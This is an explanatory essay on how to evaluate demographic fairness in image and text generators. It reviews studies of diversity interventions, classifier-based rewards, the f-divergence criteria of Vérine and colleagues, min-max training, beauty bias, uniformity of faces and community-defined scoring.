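A method that balances the gender and race of people shown for "a doctor" may also change people whose gender or race the prompt already determines, as happened in Gemini's pictures of German soldiers. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built a test for this from 756 groups of participants in historical events. They used a language model and Wikipedia to record which races or genders each group included. Two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93 percent of them correct.

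The researchers asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of each group, with and without one of two phrases calling for diversity, and used FairFace to label the faces. Without either phrase, the pictures showed on average 1.3 more of FairFace's seven racial groups than the record supported. Some of that excess may come from labelling errors or from OpenAI's own prompt rewriting. The excess rose to 2.0 with one phrase and 2.2 with the other, and the fraction of racial groups that a picture correctly included or left out fell from 65 to about 57 percent. The gender results need checking, because the paper gives identical figures for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion with one of the phrases.

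Wan and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a language model looks up who took part and adds that information to the instructions. When the facts came from Wikipedia, accuracy on race rose to about 69 percent, which was higher than when the instructions had no diversity phrase. The test is biased towards this remedy because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia.

A simpler check is to name an attribute in the prompt and see whether the picture shows it. When Gaintseva and colleagues switched off EquiSteer's gate, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a man in only about 73 percent of the pictures for which the prompt specified one, compared with 99.5 percent with the gate on. But the gate learns its threshold from prompts that name the attribute, so it could still treat a prompt as neutral when a historical scene only implies the attribute. The method for steering people separately has no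 such gate and will change the people in a picture of "four male doctors".

MultiMaxPO has no gate either, and Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that an equal target doesn't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group. They also tested 80 prompts that mention no people, such as landscapes and food. People appeared in 1.6 percent of the pictures, compared with 2.2 percent for the original model. An evaluator needs to test prompts that leave the group open, prompts that imply one, and prompts that mention no people, because a model can handle landscapes correctly and still apply an equal target to a historical scene where it doesn't fit.

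### Balancing one attribute and skewing another

A model may associate gender with age, so that adding women mostly adds young people. Suppose nearly all the people it draws for "a musician" are men, and about half of those men are young. If 90 percent of the female musicians it draws are young, an even split of men and women will make about 70 percent of the musicians young.

In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used an existing method, ITI-GEN, to balance eight attributes one at a time for 26 occupations. In over 29 percent of cases, balancing one attribute made another more skewed.

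They also developed a way to predict the effect before changing the model. To see what balancing gender would do to age, an evaluator generates equal numbers of "a male musician" and "a female musician", pools them, and measures how far the ages are from their target. The predicted effect is

$$IS = d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}},$$

where $d$ is that distance, scaled from 0 to 1. A negative value means that balancing gender makes age worse. For one model's athletes, balancing ethnicity scored $-0.40$ for gender, because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. The predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with what happened after real corrections, so they are useful for choosing what to test but can't replace the test.

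The most direct way to check a change is to label every attribute and combination of attributes before and after it. Gaintseva and colleagues applied EquiSteer to gender, race, age and body type together, and all four moved closer to equal shares on both SDXL and SANA. But some corrections worked less well together than alone. On SANA, the average gap between a racial group's share and an equal share of 20 percent fell from about 18 percentage points to 4 when EquiSteer corrected only race, but only from 24 to 11 when it corrected all four attributes.

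### Gains that depend on the prompts

Onoda and colleagues began both their training and test prompts with "a photo of the face of". When they reworded the test prompts, for instance as "a portrait of a [occupation]", MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace fairness score by only about 0.11, compared with 0.28 on the original wording. Rewording weakened EquiSteer less. On SDXL, its average distance from an even gender split was 7.5 points for the standard wording, 10 for paraphrased prompts and 12 for long ones.

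Training a model to balance gender can worsen the imbalance if the training prompts and test prompts are skewed in opposite directions. When Onoda and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev to balance gender, the original model drew 91 percent women for the training prompts but 65 percent men for the test occupations. Training therefore taught the model to draw more men. MultiMaxPO left the share of men in the test occupations at 65 percent, and the counting method raised it to 71 percent. Training on other occupations fixed the problem, with MultiMaxPO raising the fairness score from 0.71 to 0.80.

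Chen and colleagues trained Fair-GRPO on neutral prompts, then tested it on neutral prompts and on nine loaded words, such as "aggressive" and "poor". They scored how evenly the people were spread across gender, race and age. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score for neutral prompts rose from 0.67 to 0.86, but the score near the bottom of the range for loaded words rose only from 0.64 to 0.72.

Shares pooled across prompts can hide imbalances within individual prompts, even when the wording stays the same. In one test on SDXL, EquiSteer's pooled gender shares were within 1 percentage point of an even split, but the shares for individual professions were off by 17 points on average. MultiMaxPO raised the proportion of 16-picture batches containing all five racial groups from 9 to 19 percent, but a model with equal shares for every occupation would reach 86 percent. Evaluators can catch these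 failures by testing new wordings and new kinds of prompt, and by reporting the shares for each prompt separately.

### Training on a labeller's mistakes

A model rewarded by a classifier learns to produce whatever the classifier accepts, including pictures the classifier labels wrongly. CLIP, which supplied the rewards for MultiMaxPO, labelled 212 of 500 real photographs of White faces as Latino. A model could therefore get the reward for Latino faces by drawing some kinds of White face. If CLIP also did the final count, it would count those faces as Latino and the error would go unnoticed.

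Chen and colleagues report that Fair-GRPO avoided this problem, because their fairness score rose along with the reward during training. But the same classifier supplied both the reward and the labels behind the score, so the two would also rise together if the model were exploiting the classifier's mistakes. The overall score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.52 to 0.68, which may well be a real improvement, but comparing the score with the reward can't establish that.

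The remedy is to judge the model with labellers that had no part in its training. Onoda and colleagues used FairFace and a model that answers questions about pictures, and found a large improvement with both. They also compared training runs with different set sizes. Between sets of 5 and 13 pictures, the fairness score based on CLIP's labels kept rising, from 0.66 to 0.70, while the scores based on the other two labellers fell by about 0.01. These are single runs, but evaluators should look for this kind of divergence, and the researchers sensibly chose the smaller sets.

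On pictures where all three labellers agreed about race, the fairness score rose from 0.284 to 0.695, compared with 0.404 for counting. This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on disputed faces. However, these pictures give a poor estimate of the model's actual shares, because the labellers agreed on most of the faces that FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian but on only 14 to 26 percent of those it labelled Indian or Latino.

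The three programs may also share some mistakes, and Onoda and colleagues left human evaluation to future work. Human labels on a sample from before and after training would show whether people see the same change and provide the new error rates needed to correct the counts.

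## What equal shares leave unmeasured

Suppose 100 people ask a model for a doctor, and it draws 50 men and 50 women. The men differ in age, face and expression, but the women all look like the same person. The group shares are equal, so counting them doesn't reveal the problem. Vérine and colleagues call criteria based on shares brittle because a model can meet them perfectly and still generate one group badly. They propose measuring how closely a model imitates real examples of each group. That still doesn't measure how the pictures portray people, since a model can faithfully imitate stereotyped photographs.

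### Precision, recall and divergence

Precision is the fraction of a model's output that looks like real data, and recall is the fraction of the variety in the real data that the output covers. If the support of a distribution is the set of everything it can produce, then

$$\text{Precision} = Q(\text{supp}\,P), \qquad \text{Recall} = P(\text{supp}\,Q),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of real data and $Q$ is the model's. A model that draws one flawless portrait over and over has perfect precision and almost no recall. A model that draws every kind of real face, but melts 30 of every 100, has perfect recall and a precision of 70 percent.

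Neither measure takes account of how often the model produces each kind of output. An *f-divergence* does:

$$D_f(P\|Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right),$$

plus a term for real examples that the model never produces. (For pictures, an integral replaces the sum.) The function $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$, so an output that is equally likely in both distributions adds nothing. Different choices of $f$ give different measures. The choice $f(t)=t\ln t$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(t)=\frac12|t-1|$ gives total variation. If half of real women have short hair but the model gives short hair to only a quarter of the women it draws, the total variation for hair length is

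$$0.25\times\tfrac12\left|\tfrac{0.5}{0.25}-1\right| + 0.75\times\tfrac12\left|\tfrac{0.5}{0.75}-1\right| = 0.25.$$

Vérine and colleagues put precision and recall in the same family as the other measures, although higher scores are better for these two and worse for the others.

### Equal shares with unequal quality

The simplest example uses numbers in place of pictures. Negative numbers are one group and positive numbers the other. The real data form two narrow humps, centred at −0.5 and 0.5, with half the data in each. The model is a single bell curve, rescaled so that half of its output also falls on each side of zero. Its group shares are therefore equal and match the data's, whatever the curve's centre and width.

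Many such curves have the same overall Jensen–Shannon divergence of 1. With logarithms to base 2, this version of the measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. One curve fits both groups about equally well. Two others each fit one group almost perfectly, with a divergence of 0.02, and miss the other almost completely, at 1.98.

The researchers made the same point with generated faces by deliberately damaging them. In one set, they added mild noise to all the pictures and replaced some with mirrored copies of others. In the other set, they did this only to the pictures of men, but much more heavily.

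| Measure | Mild damage to both groups | Heavy damage to men only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall precision | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Overall recall | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Men's precision | 74.0% | 66.5% |
| Women's precision | 71.9% | 95.9% |
| Men's recall | 48.0% | 1.5% |
| Women's recall | 45.0% | 91.2% |

Someone who saw only the shares and the overall scores could not tell the two sets apart.

The reason is that the overall divergence is an average. Write $P_a$ and $Q_a$ for the real and generated distributions within group $a$. If the model has matching shares, each output in the group has the same ratio of real to generated probability whether or not one looks at the group alone, because the shares cancel:

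$$\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \frac{\pi_a P_a(x)}{\pi_a Q_a(x)} = \frac{P_a(x)}{Q_a(x)}.$$

The sum then splits into one part per group, which gives the paper's central lemma:

$$D_f(P\|Q) = \sum_a \pi_a\, D_f(P_a\|Q_a).$$

In the example, $0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 1.98 = 1$.

The main theorem follows from this. If the real data has equal group shares, then for any overall divergence $\epsilon$ and any gap $\gamma$ smaller than $\epsilon$, some model has exactly equal shares and an overall divergence of $\epsilon$, but its divergence for one group exceeds every other group's by at least $\gamma$. In the proof's construction, one of the $k$ groups has a divergence of $\epsilon + \gamma(k-1)/k$ and each of the others has $\epsilon - \gamma/k$, so the average is $\epsilon$.

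The theorem needs a small correction for measures that have a maximum, though the problem affects only very poor models. If the maximum is 2 and the average across two groups is 1.5, the groups can differ by at most 1, but under the theorem they could differ by up to 1.5.

### Why rare groups are most exposed

Vérine and colleagues write that a model can perform "arbitrarily worse" on one group. That is true of the ratio between the groups but not of the absolute gap. Since no group's divergence can be negative, the lemma also sets a ceiling:

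$$D_f(P_a\|Q_a) \le \frac{D_f(P\|Q)}{\pi_a}.$$

The table applies it to a fairly good model with an overall divergence of 0.1, on the scale that ends at 2.

| Group's share | Highest possible divergence for that group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 5% or less | 2.0, the maximum |

If two groups of equal size have an average divergence of 0.1, one could have a divergence of 0.1999 and the other 0.0001, a ratio of about 2,000 to 1. Even the higher figure is a mild fault, so a low average does rule out serious faults for large groups. It doesn't rule them out for a group that makes up 5 percent of the data, which the model could miss completely. Ordinary training reduces an average of this kind, so an improvement for the other 95 percent counts 19 times as much as the same improvement for the small group.

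Equal shares can help here. If an evaluator rebalances the real data so that each of five groups makes up 20 percent of it, and the model's output has the same shares, no group's divergence can exceed five times the overall figure. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population can then have a divergence of at most 0.5 in this example.

*Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) examined image generators trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example and usually makes its pictures worse. A group's share of the data did not fully explain how much worse its pictures became.

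Rare groups are also the hardest to check. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compared three generators of medical images on combinations of sex, race and age. The paper's own method came closest to the real images in all 16 combinations with at least 20 chest X-rays. For the smaller groups, the researchers could not tell the three methods apart.

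### Gaps in existing models

The theorem proves that badly unbalanced models exist, but not that developers end up with them. To test whether they do, Vérine and colleagues examined two diffusion models that generate small portraits and four language models that write short biographies in the style of Wikipedia. They fixed the shares of men and women either by discarding surplus outputs or by specifying which gender the model should generate.

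On faces, the paper's reported gaps between men and women reached 3.2 percentage points in precision and 7.7 in recall, though its full results include a recall gap of 9.7 points. On biographies, the gaps reached 25.4 points in precision and 15.1 in recall, both with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. By the paper's measures, 78 percent of that model's biographies of women resembled real ones, compared with 53 percent of its biographies of men. But its biographies of women covered only 72 percent of the variety in real ones, compared with 87 percent for men.

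In most of the tests, women had higher precision (quality) and men had higher recall (variety), so which group the model treats worse depends on which of the two one cares about more. The paper describes women as the minority group. They make up about 25 percent of the people in the biographies but 56 percent of those in the face photographs, so scarcity can't explain why the faces show the same pattern.

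The exact figures are uncertain. Overall recall is by definition a weighted average of the groups' recalls, so it must lie between them. But for one face model, the measured overall recall was 84.3 percent, below both the men's 91.7 and the women's 87.5, and for Llama 3.2 3B it was 91.4 percent, above both groups. The researchers have to estimate the support of each distribution from a sample, and the estimate evidently changes with the sample. A gap of 2 or 3 points may therefore mean little, while a gap of 25 points is harder to dismiss, although part of it could come from differences between the two sets of real biographies.

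### Equalized generative treatment

Vérine and colleagues propose a criterion that compares the groups directly. A model satisfies *equalized generative treatment*, within a tolerance $\delta$, if

$$\left| D_f(P_a\|Q_a) - D_f(P_{a'}\|Q_{a'}) \right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every pair of groups } a, a'.$$

The bell curve with divergences of 0.02 and 1.98 fails this test at any tolerance below 1.96.

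A criterion of equal quality across groups doesn't restrict each group's share of the output. A model that drew one woman for every 99 men could pass if it drew both equally well, so the criterion has to supplement a target for shares. A model that drew everyone equally badly would also pass.

A second theorem shows that requiring equal treatment can make a model worse overall. Suppose a developer's best possible model of men has a divergence of 0.1 and the best possible model of women has 0.3. Combining the two in equal shares gives an overall divergence of 0.2. Under equalized generative treatment with almost no tolerance, the overall divergence can't be much below 0.3, because the two groups' divergences must nearly match and the one for women can't go below 0.3. The developer may therefore have to make the pictures of men worse.

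### Min-max training

The paper's practical suggestion is to train on whichever group the model currently handles worst:

$$\min_Q \max_a D_f(P_a\|Q_a).$$

The program can't compute these divergences during training, so it uses the ordinary training error as a substitute. At each step it does the following:

1. It calculates the average error for each group in a small batch of examples.
2. It updates a running average for each group, giving the old value a weight of 90 percent and the new one 10 percent.
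3. It adjusts the model to reduce the error of the group with the highest running average, and ignores the other groups.

Suppose the running averages, where higher is worse, are 1.00 for men and 1.04 for women, and the next batch gives 1.10 for men and 0.98 for women. The new averages are 1.01 and 1.034, so the program trains on women, although men did worse in this batch. Without the running average, the choice would keep changing because of random differences between batches. For image generators, the program chooses separately at each noise level, because the group with the worst results can differ between stages of generating an image.

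The researchers compared min-max training with reweighting and with conditional training, which gives the model each person's gender. The table gives results for one of the face models, with the shares matched to the photographs.

| Training | Men's precision | Women's precision | Men's recall | Women's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Conditional | 96.8% | 98.4% | 91.5% | 84.7% |
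| Reweighted | 94.9% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 89.8% |
| Min-max | 96.8% | 96.7% | 86.6% | 86.4% |

Min-max training nearly eliminated both gaps, but the recall gap closed because men's recall fell from 91.7 to 86.6 percent. Women's recall also fell slightly, and FID, a measure of the distance between real and generated pictures, got worse for both groups. Reweighting left a recall gap of about 2 points but raised recall for both men and women. A developer who wanted better pictures of women would choose reweighting, even though min-max training comes closer to equal treatment.

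Vérine and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that only min-max training reduces the gaps systematically. On the other face model, with equal shares, min-max training left gaps between men and women of 2.0 points in precision and 2.3 in recall. The gaps were 0.4 and 2.2 for the original model, and no more than about half a point for reweighting. Min-max training still does better than the original model on the paper's combined score, because that score adds each group's precision and recall before comparing the groups, so men's lead in precision cancelled women's lead in recall.

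On text, min-max training slightly reduced both gaps for all four language models. The precision gaps fell from 21 to 25 points before training to 19 to 22 after. Reweighting did about as well, and conditional training widened the precision gap for two of the models. For text, the paper's combined score adds the sizes of the two gaps, so they can't cancel. Under the formula used for faces, the combined gap for Llama 3.2 1B would have risen from 9.7 to 11.8 points after min-max training. Vérine and colleagues call overall performance "competitive" in a summary for the ICML 2026 conference, which is fair for most of these models, but the evidence that min-max training is the best way to divide that performance between groups is mixed.

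The experiments also cover only two genders, and the theory assumes a labeller that never makes mistakes. For faces, the researchers calculate precision and recall from numerical descriptions produced by the same program that labels men and women. If the program relies on makeup to recognise women, it may mislabel women without makeup and give a wrong measure of how varied the pictures of women are. For biographies, the labeller counts gendered words, a rule the paper describes as perfect in one place and noisy in another.

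A more basic limit is the choice of target. Suppose the real photographs of women mostly show young women smiling, while those of men show all ages and moods. A model that copied both sets exactly would reproduce this difference, yet it would satisfy equalized generative treatment because its divergence would be zero for each group.

### Equal numbers and unequal looks

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, October 2026) measured one aspect of portrayal that neither criterion covers. The researchers gave 27 image systems prompts that combined 14 racial, ethnic or national categories, two sexes and eight occupations. They requested five images for each combination, so the group shares were equal by design, assuming that the systems followed the prompts. No prompt mentioned looks. Including images from some less specific prompts, they analysed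 51,300 generated faces.

The researchers asked 550 American adults to rate the attractiveness of a sample of the generated faces, mixed with photographs of real people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. Faces from all 23 systems with enough rated images to compare scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

The gain was uneven across racial groups. Alvero and colleagues tested this with three programs that predict how attractive people will find a face. All three ranked the faces generated from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people in the bottom three places, although the top group differed between programs. The programs may simply be biased toward White faces, so the researchers also ran them on photographs. The table shows how much higher White faces scored than Black faces on average, in standard deviations.

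| Program | Photographs | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The generators therefore seem to widen a gap that already exists in the photographs or in how the programs score faces. A constant preference for White faces can't explain the increase, but the programs may raise their scores more for the same polish on a White face than on a Black one. Their scores also match the human ratings imperfectly, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.61, and SCUT narrowly missed the standard that the researchers had set in advance.

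The study then tested whether such faces affect how people judge real candidates. In a simulated hiring exercise, 570 Americans saw eight job applicants with either real faces, retouched versions of those faces, or generated ones. Everyone also rated the same 12 real candidates, who were mixed in with the eight. People who saw the generated faces advanced the 12 candidates to an interview 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for people who saw the real faces. They also rated the 12 slightly less trustworthy and less suitable for the job. Retouched faces had no such effect.

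The result for interviews was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had picked generated faces with very high ratings. The generated and real faces also differed in racial mix and polish, so attractiveness may not be the cause. The experiment is a reason to take portrayal seriously, but it doesn't show how much harm ordinary generated pictures do.

Doh and colleagues found that two versions of Stable Diffusion also link attractiveness to unrelated positive traits. Faces generated with words like "intelligent" or "trustworthy" generally resembled those generated with "attractive", and faces generated with the opposite words resembled "unattractive" ones. A request for a trustworthy doctor may therefore produce a better-looking doctor, whatever the doctor's demographic group.

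### Less variety within a group

A model can also show a group often enough but always in the same way. When Doh and colleagues asked for Asian people, both versions of Stable Diffusion generated only people who looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese. A count with a single "Asian" category would miss this. The result comes from looking through the pictures, not from a formal measurement, but viewers can easily see this kind of pattern.

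Mucher and colleagues audited three generators for uniformity, measured as how similar the faces in a group are to one another, minus how similar they are to faces in other groups. They calculated this with a program that turns each face into a list of numbers. For all three generators, faces labelled Black were more alike than those in any other racial group. Faces with darker skin were also more alike. In images from Google's Imagen 4 Fast, the darkest faces had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for the next-darkest range of skin tones.

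That comparison rests on only 40 dark-skinned faces, because Imagen generated so few. The similarity may also arise because the program that compares faces is worse at distinguishing dark-skinned people, or because the labeller recognises only the most typical Black faces and so selects a uniform set. Applying the same measure to photographs, as Alvero and colleagues did for attractiveness, would show how much of the similarity comes from the generators.

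The same problem occurs in text. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of language models' output, distinguishes *erasure*, in which a group disappears, from *stereotyping*, in which the group appears only in fixed roles. It cites Lee and Jeon's (2025) finding that generated text about minority identities is more predictable than other text. Group shares can reveal erasure but not stereotyping, because a model could end erasure by writing the same story about a minority character a thousand times.

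### Stereotypes that a count can and cannot detect

Some stereotypes do show up in group shares if an evaluator calculates the shares separately for each prompt. *BiasIG* found that newer image models are fairly balanced between men and women overall, but draw White people more often for favourable concepts and marginalised groups more often for unfavourable ones. Comparing each group's share of the images for "a rich person" and "a poor person" would reveal this pattern.

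Other stereotypes don't affect any group's share. Smith and colleagues describe research in which a prompt such as "boy feeding woman" produced a woman feeding a boy. The picture still contains one boy and one woman, so counting them doesn't reveal that their roles are reversed. Counts also miss stereotypes in clothing, posture and setting.

Stereotyping may be worse in pictures that tell a story. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested six image models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, on photographs, storyboards and comics. The researchers judged whether each picture implied a stereotyped answer to a test question. Storyboards and comics were more stereotyped than single photographs. Only one person judged each picture, though a pilot had found high agreement between judges.

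Equal shares would make little sense as a target for disability, and much of the criticism concerns how disabled people are portrayed. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) summarises two earlier studies in which disabled people assessed generated pictures. The studies found that the models mostly showed disabled people as wheelchair users, often sad or lonely, and usually White. Sometimes the equipment was more prominent than the person. A model that included more disabled people but drew them all this way might do more harm than one that left them out.

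One response is to let the people concerned define a good picture. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three organisations, one for people with impaired vision in Kenya and two for people of short stature, one in Kenya and one in the United States. Each had collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. The organisation for people with impaired vision, for instance, wanted pictures of blind students in education and work, because many people in Kenya assume that schooling is wasted on blind students. A leader of each organisation then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5.

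Standard automatic scores barely correlated with these ratings. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, had rank correlations of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.13 with the three leaders' ratings. The researchers trained a separate model on each leader's ratings, and these models had correlations of 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 on new prompts. When used as filters, the models let through 20 to 50 percent of the pictures the leaders had rated badly and 69 to 90 percent of those they had rated well.

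The correlations are modest, and one person's ratings represent a whole community. When the leader of the Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision rated pictures twice, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. The picture a community prefers may also differ from an accurate one, so this approach, like group shares, still requires someone to decide what the target should be.

Equal representation can require unpaid or poorly paid work from the people it is meant to help if developers aren't careful. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants in a study of cultural images wanted communities themselves to judge the results instead of relying on a checklist. They also worried that companies would take their cultural knowledge and leave them no control over it.

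### Why counting is still worthwhile

Mucher and colleagues say direct counts of racial groups are prone to superficial effects, but they also publish a single score for how far each model's shares are from census figures, because it allows a quick comparison. The main argument for counting is that it takes little work. With 400 pictures and a reliable labeller, an evaluator can estimate a share to within about 5 percentage points. By contrast, Vérine and colleagues used 20,000 generated faces for each gender, plus as many real ones, to calculate precision and recall. To calculate these measures for a prompt such as "a CEO", an evaluator would need a large set of real photographs of female CEOs. Few such sets exist, and someone would have to decide whether the women in them are a fair sample.

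Counting also has to come before most of the other checks. If a model never draws a group, there are no pictures of that group to assess for quality, variety or stereotypes. Imagen 4 Fast drew only 172 people labelled Black in 15,000 pictures. That is a serious finding in itself, and it leaves few pictures for studying how the model portrays Black people.

Equal counts can't rule out the faults described here, but some of them are easy to look for. The evaluator already has the pictures and can compare a hundred from each group side by side. That would be enough to notice if all the women doctors had the same face, though not to measure a 2-point gap in recall.
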